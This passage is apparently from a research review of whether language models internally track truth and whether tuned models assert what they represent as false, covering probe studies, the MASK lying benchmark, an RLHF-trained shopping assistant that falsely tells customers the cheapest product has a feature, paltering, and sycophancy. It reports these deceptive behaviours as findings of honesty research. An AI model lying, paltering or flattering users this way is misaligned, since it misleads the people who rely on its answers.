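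Tuning did make truth probes worse at detecting sycophantic answers. When the model had to choose between its own answer and a user's, probes trained on ordinary statements detected sycophantic answers with an AUC of 0.74 in the base versions of both the 70B and 8B Llama models. The AUC was only 0.62 in the tuned 70B model and 0.59 in the tuned 8B model. The Qwen models showed a similar decline only when the probes were trained with a different setting. A truth direction can therefore survive tuning for plain statements but become less useful for judging what a model tells its users.

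None of these comparisons isolates the effect of preference training. Du and colleagues' instruction-tuned Llama was trained on the separate Tülu 3 data, so it is not an earlier stage of Meta's Instruct version. The Instruct version was also trained with DPO, but its results reflect the combined effect of that preference training and everything else Meta did after pretraining.

*GRAFT* compares four instruction-tuned models with their versions after preference training. It uses spectral torsion, a geometric measure of how representations change through a model's layers. Spectral torsion was 20 to 46 times larger for concepts about norms and values than for factual concepts. This suggests that preference training changes representations of facts relatively little, although the study did not test whether a truth probe trained on one version works on the other.

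Evidence about another direction suggests that most of the movement may happen before preference training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared OLMo models at different training stages, using a direction that indicates whether a model is being tested. The cosine similarity between the base version's direction and those of the tuned versions was 0.72 in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model. The direction hardly moved after instruction tuning, with a similarity of at least 0.998 between the instruction-tuned, DPO and reasoning versions. If truth directions behave the same way, a probe trained on the instruction-tuned model should transfer to the final model even better than one trained on the base model.

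## Whether the direction tracks truth or something that goes with it

A probe learns to separate statements people labelled true from those they labelled false, and it could do this using properties other than truth. True statements tend to be more plausible, more familiar from the training text and more widely accepted. If the prompt asks for a verdict, the activations may also encode the word the model is about to produce. A direction for any of these properties could survive tuning just as well as a direction for truth.

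Herrmann and Levinstein argue that better test sets can't fully solve this problem. People can label only statements they are confident are true or false, and the true ones are nearly all widely believed and easy to find in textbooks. A probe that detected wide belief would therefore score almost as well as one that detected truth, and would score better if some labels were popular mistakes. What is true and what is widely believed can differ on disputed or poorly understood questions, which test sets usually leave out.

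### Negated statements

In Herrmann and Levinstein's 2023 tests, six probes that read activations from LLaMA 30B, an early base model, failed on negated statements, and five of them did worse than chance. New probes still did poorly when their training data included the affirmative version of every test statement and negated statements on another subject.

Herrmann and Levinstein had no more success with contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that needs no labels. CCS gives a probe a statement x and its negation, and trains the probe's outputs p to minimise

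(1 − p(x) − p(not x))² + min(p(x), p(not x))²

The first term is zero when the two outputs add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. The probes reached low values on this measure, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%. Some had learned to detect the word "not". A probe that outputs 1 for every sentence without "not" and 0 for every sentence with it scores a perfect zero, whether or not the sentences are true. Other properties also pass the test. For example, the sum of the probability that x is both true and widely believed and the probability that x is false or not widely believed is 1.

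Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, replied that the problem was in the models. For each of six topics, they trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negations of those statements.

| Model | Topics on which probes transferred to negations |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and Instruct | 4 of 6 |
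| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Instruct | 6 of 6 |

From Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, the choice among four probe designs hardly mattered. However, any AUC above 0.5 counted as a success, so a probe could "transfer" while doing only slightly better than guessing. Probes trained on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random parameters had an AUC between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the real model. The separation therefore comes from the model's training, but training would also produce familiarity with particular sentences.

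The layer also makes a large difference. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports results for every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect on such sentences from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, its AUC on negated sentences was about 0, meaning it ranked almost every false statement above every true one. A probe that registered only whether the city and the country belong together would do the same. In the middle layers, probes trained on the plain sentences worked on both plain and negated ones.

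The change appears in the activations as a shift from a direction that reverses when a sentence contains "not" to one that stays the same. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the stable one for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about a third, and after that the stable one accounted for more. Bao and colleagues used layers 12 and 13 for the 8B models, so they may have read the activations at slightly too early a layer. This can't explain the failures in LLaMA 30B, where Herrmann and Levinstein used late layers, but that was also an older model.

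Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, blamed the probes instead. They trained new probes on negated statements and found no loss of performance, so they concluded that the models' representations were robust to negation. But a probe trained only on negated sentences can succeed by learning the match between city and country in reverse. Their result shows that the information is present, but it doesn't show that plain and negated sentences share a direction. The middle-layer results are better evidence of a shared direction.

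### Unusual wording, harder tasks and added context

Haller and colleagues found much less robustness to other kinds of rewording. They added typos and stray punctuation, translated statements into French and Spanish, and rearranged sentences to follow the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"). Because they trained and tested probes on the altered text each time, a drop in AUC would mean that true and false statements had become harder to separate, not just that a probe trained on the original text no longer worked.

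They compared the results with perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a text a lower probability. On simple statements in their original wording, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reached an AUC of at least 0.96 with a linear probe, a non-linear probe and P(True), the probability the model gives to the answer "true". All three AUCs fell as perplexity rose, and P(True) fell fastest. The separation between true and false statements also degraded about as quickly on exam questions the model had answered correctly, so a correct answer to the usual wording does not guarantee that the separation will hold when the wording changes.

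Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the largest of the ten models, had the steepest decline with the non-linear probe, and Gemma-3 4B had almost none. This does not fit well with the finding that larger models handle negation better. However, P(True) was slightly more robust in larger models, so the 70B model may still have encoded the information in a form that the probe did not recover.

A familiarity signal would produce this kind of decline, but so could heavy typos that make a name unrecognisable or mistakes introduced by machine translation. Translation lowered the AUC sharply while hardly changing perplexity, which a simple familiarity account would not predict. The most familiar topics were also not the most robust. Statements about electrical engineering held up well despite starting with high perplexity, while statements about American history degraded sharply despite starting with low perplexity.

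*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* gives stronger evidence against familiarity. A layer-25 probe trained on bare sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUC of 0.96 on three sets of city statements. One set contained only negated statements, and the probe's AUC on it must have been at least 0.88 for the average to be that high. Marks and Tegmark found that text probability is negatively correlated with truth on those negated statements, at least in LLaMA-2-70B, so a probe for probable text should have ranked them backwards. The prompt also did not ask the model to judge the statements, so the probe is unlikely to have been detecting an upcoming answer.

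The same probes fail when the model has to combine several facts or calculations. One task used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of only 0.57 on lists of five, though one trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. In arithmetic, probes trained on expressions with two operations stayed below 0.65 on expressions with three. The study included no test of whether the model itself could judge these statements, so there may have been little or no verdict for the probes to find, as with the longer ant routes in Villuri and colleagues' experiments.

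Adding context before a statement also changes the activations. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, told four tuned models to write a completion that either supported or refuted a statement, with and without a relevant passage. Each statement's "truth vector" was the activations just before the true completion minus those just before the false one. Adding the passage turned this vector by nearly 90 degrees in the early layers and much less in the middle layers, though the angle never fell to zero. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned turned it further than passages that agreed.

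These angles are weaker evidence about truth than the name of the vector suggests. For each statement, the two completions are always "support" and "refute", and the truth label only determines the order of subtraction. Swapping the label would reverse both the vector with context and the vector without it, so the angle between them would stay the same. Adarsh and colleagues therefore measured how context changes the model's preparation to support or refute a statement, regardless of which is correct.

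### The case of common misconceptions

TruthfulQA is a better test because its questions target false beliefs that many people hold. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, gave models questions followed by a correct or an incorrect answer. They scored the answers with a version of the difference-of-means probe, after reducing the activations to a few dimensions. They compared this readout with P(True), here the probability of "Yes" when they asked the model whether the answer was correct. The AUCs for Qwen2-7B-Instruct were:

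| | TruthfulQA | SciQ | FEVER | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Internal readout | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

On science questions, fact-checking claims and everyday reasoning, the readout added almost nothing to the model's own verdict. On misconceptions, the verdict was no better than chance, and moving the threshold would not help. In another comparison in the same paper, P(True) had an AUC of 0.64 and a probe had an AUC of 0.94 for the same model, so the size of the gap depends on how the test is set up.

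One interpretation is that the model contains information that the popular answer is wrong, but its output doesn't reflect this. Another is that the readout learned what TruthfulQA's wrong answers look like. The readout had hundreds of labelled examples from that dataset, while P(True) had none.

Much of the evidence suggests that the direction tracks something that goes with truth, rather than truth itself. When Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA alone and tested them on the three ordinary sets, the average AUC was 0.66 for Qwen2-7B and 0.39 for Mistral-7B. They also trained probes on GPT-2, a base model with only 124 million parameters, and tested each probe on the same set it was trained on. With one standard set-up, the AUC was 0.77 on TruthfulQA but only 0.63 on SciQ and 0.61 on CommonsenseQA. A model with so little usable information about school science is unlikely to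 have much about why popular beliefs are wrong, so differences in style are a simpler explanation for the higher TruthfulQA score. Among the individual features in GPT-2 that correlated with the labels, hedging and abstract concepts went with incorrect answers, while names, numbers and specific facts went with correct ones. These correlations were weak, at most 0.24.

Some controls suggest that the direction tracks truth rather than something that goes with it. A probe that used only the length of the answer had an AUC of 0.54, so length does not explain the result. The readout also reached 0.93 on reworded answers to new questions. But the rewording only added openings such as "To be precise" and left the rest of the answer unchanged, so this test can't rule out that the readout relies on clues in the answer's wording.

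Training the readout on several datasets at once raised Qwen2-7B's average AUC on a held-out dataset from 0.66 to 0.91. This is good evidence of a shared signal for correct answers, but the average covers only the three ordinary datasets. Training the readout on ordinary questions and testing it on TruthfulQA would test whether the model has hidden knowledge about misconceptions, because a high score could not come from having learned the style of TruthfulQA's wrong answers.

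### Two explanations of why probes fail

Two hypotheses published in 2026 offer different reasons why a probe can work on one set of statements and fail on another. Ying and colleagues proposed the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, which holds that a model has many truth directions. Some apply to nearly every kind of statement, some to a few kinds and some to only one. A probe trained on a single kind of statement learns a mixture of these directions, so it may fail on other kinds even though a more general direction exists. If the hypothesis is right, training on more varied statements should recover the general direction.

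Probes trained on one kind of ordinary statement worked well on the others, including statements about ethics, but had AUCs of only about 0.55 on sycophantic answers and on a set where the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. In the dishonest set, the user expected false statements, so true ones counted as lies. A probe that tracked only factual truth would have ranked this set backwards, with an AUC near 0, while a probe that tracked what suits the context would have had an AUC near 1. The actual AUC of about 0.55 fits neither explanation. A probe trained on the dishonest set had an AUC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it had partly learned factual truth in reverse.

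A probe trained on all the sets together worked on all of them. Ying and colleagues then removed its direction from the activations and trained another probe, repeating this until they had five perpendicular directions that each worked across the sets. After removing these and other shared directions, they still found directions that were accurate for one kind of statement and close to chance for the rest.

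A direction that works everywhere may still combine several separate signals. Suppose true statements about cities score high on one activation and true statements about logic score high on another. Adding the two activations gives a direction that works for both, even though nothing in the model represents truth in general. Ying and colleagues consider this possibility themselves. The evidence for a general truth direction would be stronger if the direction also worked on a kind of statement very different from any in its training data.

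The other hypothesis does without a truth signal. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, argue that the directions reflect how likely the model is to give each answer. They add up the probabilities of all the responses that lead to the same answer and call the total the answer's mass. If three answers have masses of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the activations after each answer should rank them in that order, whichever is correct. The activations before the answer should reflect how concentrated the masses are, measured as the sum of their squares:

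0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54

In four base models, a linear probe predicted which of two unseen questions was more likely to get the same answer on two independent attempts. It was correct 63% to 78% of the time.

The hypothesis predicts that a correctness probe will work when the correct answer has the most probability mass, and will reverse when a wrong answer does. To test this, Yu and colleagues trained some probes on pairs where the model favoured the correct answer and others on pairs where it favoured a wrong one. They gave the correct answer the positive label in both cases. On the same unseen questions, the first group of probes chose the correct answer more often than a baseline that picks the answer with the highest average log-probability per token, and the second group chose it less often than the baseline. This held for all twelve combinations of model and dataset.

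They also trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to predict which one the model preferred. The table shows how often each method chose the correct answer on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

| Base model | Log-probability baseline | Probe trained on clear preferences | Probe trained only on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0% | 79.4% | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.4% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
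| Gemma-3-4B | 55.6% | 73.0% | 69.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65.4% | 86.6% | 83.3% |

The probes had therefore learned something that distinguishes preferred answers from less preferred ones, and this was enough to find most of the correct answers. This doesn't show that the probes had more information than the models' outputs contain, because they learned from the models' preferences among lettered options, which can predict the correct answer better than the log-probability of its full text.

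These results are also consistent with the direction tracking a model's beliefs. If a base model has learned a misconception, the misconception should be both its most probable answer and the answer its activations mark as true. To distinguish belief from probability, researchers need cases in which a model gives one answer but its activations would mark another as true. Such cases are more likely in tuned models, which Yu and colleagues did not test.

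On TruthfulQA, the readout had an AUC of 0.93, while P(True) had 0.48. A readout that reflected only the probability mass of each answer could not rank answers better than the masses do. P(True) is a different measure from mass, so the gap doesn't refute the hypothesis that the readout reflects only mass. It does suggest that the readout used something else, which could be knowledge of the facts or the style of the answers. The readout is also unlikely to have simply reversed the model's preferences. Those preferences are mostly right on ordinary questions, so a reversed readout should have scored well below 0.5 there, but the readout for Qwen2-7B scored 0.66.

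### When an internal signal counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They argue that meeting only one is not enough.

Accuracy requires the representation to be right about matters where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. Probes easily meet this condition for simple facts, but most tests use text the researchers supplied. When Cho and colleagues applied their readout to answers Qwen2-7B had chosen itself on CommonsenseQA, the AUC dropped from 0.96 to 0.69. The signal is therefore much less accurate on the model's own answers, where an outside reader would most want to use it.

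Coherence requires the values for related statements to fit together. If a statement gets a high value, its negation should get a low one, and "A and B" should never get a higher value than "A" alone. Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on single statements in Llama-3.1-8B also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", though less well with "or" on three of the six topics. This supports coherence but doesn't establish it, because a probe could rank every statement correctly and still give both a statement and its negation a probability of more than 0.5. The losses Haller and colleagues found also count against coherence, since the same claim should get the same value in French as in English.

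Uniformity requires the model to represent truth in the same way across subjects. The transfer from sums to cities supports this, as does the success of training on several datasets. But for Qwen2-7B, a probe trained on TruthfulQA had an AUC of only 0.24 on HaluEval, which pairs questions about a passage with correct and invented answers. A probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.98. The signal is therefore uniform over some families of statements, and one has to test whether it extends to a new family.

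The fourth condition, use, requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces its output. Cho and colleagues shifted Qwen2-7B's activations along the correctness direction while it answered TruthfulQA questions. The error rate was 61% with the strongest shift towards "incorrect" and 52% with the strongest shift towards "correct", while shifts along random directions changed it by less than one percentage point. They scored each answer by the words it shared with reference answers, so part of the effect could be a change of vocabulary.

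Yu and colleagues found that a direction can affect answers without making them more accurate. They built a vector from the differences between correct and wrong answers in Gemma-3-4B and added it to the activations. This strengthened whichever preference the model already had. When the model favoured the wrong answer, the vector raised that answer's probability more than the correct one's.

When Ying and colleagues tested factual recall, the specific directions helped on average, but the general one did not. The model may therefore not rely on the directions closest to a general sense of truth when it answers.

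## When tuned models say what they would mark as false

A model can label a statement false when asked directly, then assert the same statement in another conversation. A true-or-false test can't reveal this because it contains only direct questions. Researchers therefore compare what a model says during a realistic task with its elicited belief, which is its answer to a neutral question on the same matter.

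### Comparing statements with elicited beliefs

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,500 test cases for this comparison in *The MASK Benchmark*. Each case has a proposition with a checkable answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). It also has a pressure prompt, which gives the model a task that a false statement would help with, such as writing a press statement or a grant proposal.

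The model first responds to the pressure prompt. In separate conversations, it answers a neutral question about the proposition three times. If the proposition has a yes-or-no answer, the model also answers two indirect questions about related details. When these answers conflict, or the model lacks the information, the case counts as "no belief". A second language model converts every reply into a value for the proposition ("above 5%" or "not above 5%"), and a program compares the values.

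The model is honest if its statement under pressure matches its elicited belief, and it lies if the two differ. Evasive replies and cases without an elicited belief count as neither. Accuracy is a separate score that compares the elicited belief with the truth. If a model's elicited belief is wrongly that the poverty rate was below 5%, and it repeats this under pressure, it is honest but inaccurate.

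| Model | Honest | Lied | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 27.2% | 43.5% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 78.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.8% | 53.5% | 71.6% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 72.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 23.0% |

Grok 2 and Llama 3.1 405B were almost equally accurate, but Grok 2 lied more than twice as often. Repeating the pressure prompt exposed more lies. With ten tries per case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied at least once in 42.1% of cases and GPT-4o in 63.0%. The newest model in the study dates from February 2025, so these rates may not hold for current models.

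Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while the honesty score, the share of cases without a lie, fell (−0.60). Part of the fall comes from the scoring, which counts a model as honest when it has no consistent belief to contradict. This is largely why Llama 3.2 1B rarely lied. When Ren and colleagues excluded cases where a model had no consistent belief, the correlation with honesty was still negative but weaker, and it disappeared when they counted whether a model lied at least once in ten tries. The results show that larger models were no more honest, but are only weak evidence that they were less honest.

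The automatic scoring agreed with the researchers' own labels in 86.4% of 150 cases. After GPT-4o responded to each pressure prompt, the researchers asked it to step out of its assigned role and judge whether its statement had been true. Its verdicts matched the automatic scoring in 83.6% of the clear cases, so GPT-4o could usually mark its own false statements as false.

It is less certain that all these statements are lies. On the usual definition, a liar also intends someone to believe the falsehood, and the study builds that intention into the prompts instead of testing for it. Some prompts instruct the model to write disinformation or to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. A model that does so is complying with a request, and Marks and Tegmark distinguish such compliance from what a model represents as true. In other cases, the system prompt privately gives the model facts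 and encourages it to tell the user something else, which is much closer to ordinary lying. None of the six kinds of prompt accounted for most of the lies, so compliance with writing requests can't explain the whole result.

The study doesn't show what preference training contributed, because it has no scores for the same models before tuning. A simple instruction to be honest and truthful raised the honesty score by 12.2% for Llama-2-7B and 8.8% for Llama-2-13B, but both models still lied.

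### A shopping assistant trained to satisfy customers

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison of models before and after preference training. The title borrows a term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for things said without caring whether they are true.

Two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, played the assistant in an online shop. The customer could see only the prices of three products and asked which of them had a particular feature. The assistant also had a list of the products' features. The researchers prepared three versions of this list: one said the cheapest product had the feature, one said it didn't, and one didn't specify. The cheapest product matters most because a customer would be happiest to find the feature at the lowest price. This turned 1,200 original scenarios into 3,600.

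The models then went through RLHF with a reward for immediate user satisfaction. Another language model classified what the assistant told the customer. The table shows how often the assistant claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

| What the list said about the feature | Llama-3-8b, before RLHF | Llama-3-8b, after | Llama-2-7b, before RLHF | Llama-2-7b, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
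| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

In one scenario, the customer needed a microwave with a quick-start button. The list confirmed the button for two of the three products but not for the cheapest. Before RLHF, Llama-3-8b reported this correctly. Afterwards, it told the customer that all three had the button and recommended the cheapest.

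In signal detection terms, Llama-3-8b's sensitivity (d′) to whether a product had or lacked the feature fell from about 2.3 to 1.5, so its claims depended less on the list than before. Its criterion moved further, from about 0 to −1.2, which means it leaned strongly towards saying that the feature was there.

Liang and colleagues measured indifference to truth with what they call the Bullshit Index:

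BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ × √(q(1 − q))

For each statement, the model's belief p is the probability it gives to the statement being true when asked directly, and its claim is either "true" or "false". μ₁ is the average belief for the statements it claims are true, and μ₀ is the average for those it claims are false. σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, q is the share of "true" claims, and r is the correlation between beliefs and claims. An index near 0 means the claims follow the beliefs or systematically reverse them, as a consistent liar's would. An index near 1 means the claims are almost unrelated to the beliefs.

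Suppose a model has beliefs of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 about four statements. If it claims that the first two are true and the others false, the correlation r between its beliefs and claims is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it claims that only the first and third are true, r is 0.14 and the index is 0.86. The index in the shop rose by 0.285 after RLHF.

According to Liang and colleagues, the model becomes uncommitted to reporting the truth more than it becomes confused about what is true. They base this on comparing the assistant's claims about products with its answers to direct questions about them. After RLHF, the assistant made many more positive claims. The increase was especially large for products that it gave a low probability of having the feature when asked directly.

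This reading is plausible, but several features of the experiment weaken the evidence for it. The index doesn't distinguish indifference from a lean towards one answer. If the model in the example claims that the first three statements are true, its index rises from 0.01 to 0.35, even though the only statement it denies is still the one it believes least. The assistant's criterion moved so far that some of the rise in the index probably reflects this lean.

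The measure of belief has problems too. The direct question allowed only "yes, it contains the feature" or "no, it does not", even when the list didn't specify, so the model couldn't answer that it lacked the information, which was the correct belief in those scenarios. The measure also relied on the probability of the answer's first token. RLHF can distort such probabilities, so the training that changed the model's claims may also have changed the measure of its belief. A probe on the activations before and after RLHF would have been a more independent check.

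The strongest evidence for this interpretation comes from products that lacked the feature. The list in the prompt clearly showed that it was missing, and before RLHF, Llama-3-8b falsely claimed that these products had it only 11.8% of the time. Training on customer satisfaction seems unlikely to have left the model unable to read the list. But the task required reading a list rather than recalling facts from pretraining, so it is weaker evidence of whether a model would misreport what it has learned.

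The reward was also close to a worst case, since the customer couldn't check any feature and training rewarded satisfaction in the moment. The researchers looked for four kinds of misleading language, including vague qualifiers and claims without evidence. After RLHF, these were 27 to 58 percentage points more common in the shop, but only 8 to 10 points more common in a broader set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 different assistant roles.

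The largest increase in the shop was in paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Paltering was also associated with a larger loss on the study's measure of how well purchases served customers, 0.89 after RLHF compared with 0.49 before. The model might correctly mark every sentence of such a reply as true, so comparing statements with beliefs one at a time would miss the deception. Paltering is also hard to judge reliably. Human raters agreed only slightly about which replies contained it, although the automatic judge matched the majority of them 70% of the time.

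The index values for larger models are hard to use. For GPT-4o-mini, Liang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.48 and an index of 0.952, but their formula would give 0.52 for that correlation.

### Whether preference training causes sycophancy

A reward for pleasing customers produced false claims in the shop, but ordinary preference training also rewards many other qualities. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary preference training causes sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's stated view but answers differently when asked neutrally.

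The theoretical case that it can comes from Shapira and colleagues. Under the usual RLHF objective, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees with probability p. Let m₁ be the average factor for answers that agree and m₀ the average for answers that correct the user. After training, the probability of agreement is

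p′ = p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

Agreement becomes more likely exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. If m₁ is twice m₀, a starting model that agrees 30% of the time rises to 46%, while one that agrees 1% of the time rises only to 2%. A model that rarely agrees with the false belief before tuning therefore still rarely agrees afterward. Because the factors grow exponentially with reward, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can make m₁ larger than m₀ even when most corrections score better.

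To find out how often agreeing with a user earns a higher reward than correcting them, Shapira and colleagues collected prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or doubts a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average reward. They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies grew, agreement increased on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher on average and decreased on the others. A model trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic than its instruction-tuned predecessor.

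Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three open model families whose developers released a version from every stage of training. They used three tests of sycophancy. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer about mathematics or medicine when the user objects. A test by Perez and colleagues measures how often the model sides with the user's opinions on politics, philosophy and language research, where 50% would be neutral. ELEPHANT measures how often the model's advice flatters the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a questionable premise.

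| Measure | Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
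| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. After instruction tuning, every model already scored at least 92% of what it would score after preference training. The largest increase at any later stage came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which raised OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions by 11.7 points.

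SycEval is the most useful of the three measures for studying the gap between what models state and what they believe, because the model has already given the correct answer before the user objects. The other two don't establish how the model would have answered a neutral prompt. On SycEval, all three models were most sycophantic before any tuning, and preference training reduced the score in two of them. This is hard to reconcile with the view that models learn to please users mainly from raters. A base model may give way when a user objects because people often do so in the text it was trained on.

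Yang and colleagues also examined the training data, using a direction in the models' activations that separates sycophantic answers from others. Instruction data and preference data activated this direction about equally on average, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many instruction examples. The preferred answers did activate the direction more than the rejected ones in all three model families, so the preference data pushed somewhat towards sycophancy.

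The study has limits that matter for larger commercial models. Its models have at most 8 billion parameters, and their developers trained them with DPO or a related method rather than reinforcement learning with a reward model. Stronger models that had already gone through preference training wrote part of the instruction data, so some of the sycophancy the small models picked up during instruction tuning could have come from the stronger models' preference training.

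The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Shapira and colleagues specified the condition under which a reward increases agreement and found that it held on a minority of prompts. Since the condition holds on only some prompts, preference training could raise overall sycophancy in one model and lower it in another, much as Yang and colleagues observed. Together, the studies suggest that preference training can amplify sycophancy but is often not its main source.

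### What happens inside a model that gives way

When a model agrees with a false belief, it may have missed the mistake, or it may have detected it and agreed anyway. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) argues for the second explanation, based on a study of twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

Pandey ranked every attention head, the part of a layer that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, in two ways. The first ranking was by how much a head's output differed between prompts where the user suggested a wrong answer and prompts where the user suggested the right one. The second used separate questions and ranked heads by how much their output differed between false and true statements with no user opinion. In Gemma-2-2B, the two rankings shared 13 of their top 15 heads, where chance would produce about one. Across the twelve models,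 the overlap ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%. Many of the heads were also involved when a model followed an instruction to lie.

When Pandey silenced the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, sycophancy rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging facts barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The heads therefore helped the model resist the user. But the steady accuracy complicates the claim that they detect the error, because if the model relied on them to recognise false statements, silencing them should have made its factual judgements worse. Either the model had another way to reach those judgements, or the heads respond to falsehood but the model doesn't use them to identify it. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 50% both before and after, so any damage would have been hard to detect.

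The evidence is also weaker for large models. Silencing the heads did not have the same effect at 70 billion parameters, which Pandey attributes to other components taking over their function. Other interventions still worked. For instance, removing the sycophancy direction from Llama-3.3-70B's activations made it agree with users 27 percentage points more often.

Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B share a base model but differ in post-training. Llama 3.1 agreed with users' false beliefs 39% of the time, and Llama 3.3 only 3.5%. The number of shared heads among the top 72 was similar, at 57 in Llama 3.1 and 51 in Llama 3.3. Pandey also trained two smaller models with DPO to resist users' mistakes. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B, but a probe trained on sycophancy detected false statements about as well as before. Preference training can therefore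 greatly change how often a model defers to users without changing much the signal that separates true statements from false ones.

A few months earlier, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) had reached a different conclusion in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*. They asked Gemma-3-4B questions from TruthfulQA, then replied to each answer with "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" The model abandoned 40.7% of its correct answers.

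Genadi and colleagues steered the model by shifting the outputs of selected attention heads. Shifting them along a direction for truthfulness made both the first and second answers more accurate but hardly changed how often the model abandoned a correct answer. Shifting them away from a direction for sycophancy reduced that rate to 34.4%, and in Llama-3.2-3B from 51.7% to 25.0%. About a third of the top heads for truthfulness were also among the top heads for sycophancy, and the two directions were slightly opposed on average. Genadi and colleagues inferred that factual accuracy and resistance to pressure from users depend on different mechanisms.

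Pandey disputes this inference because the same head can write different information in different directions. For example, agreement with users' opinions involved many of the same heads as agreement on facts, but the two directions were almost perpendicular. The experiments also used different kinds of pressure, which a model might handle differently. Pandey's users stated a wrong belief at the start. In the experiments by Genadi and colleagues, users questioned an answer the model had already given, and the heads linked to sycophancy mostly drew information from the user's objection and the apology that followed.

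Both results could therefore be right. The heads that respond to false statements can overlap with those that affect deference, even though strengthening a truth signal does little to stop a model from deferring. This weak effect matters more than the overlap for the optimistic reading of true-or-false scores, because it means that a better internal representation of facts would not by itself keep a model from contradicting them. However, the direct comparison of the two kinds of steering covers only one model, which has 4 billion parameters.

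Further evidence that models often have the right answer when they defer comes from a training method that never uses correct answers. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, had a model answer the same true-or-false question many times while a user pressed a particular view. Each response also had to predict how the other responses would be divided. One part of the reward was

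log(actual share giving this answer / predicted share giving this answer)

If 60% of responses are "false" but the typical prediction was 40%, a "false" response earns log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and a "true" response earns about −0.41. The rest of the reward was for predicting the shares accurately, and the method failed without it.

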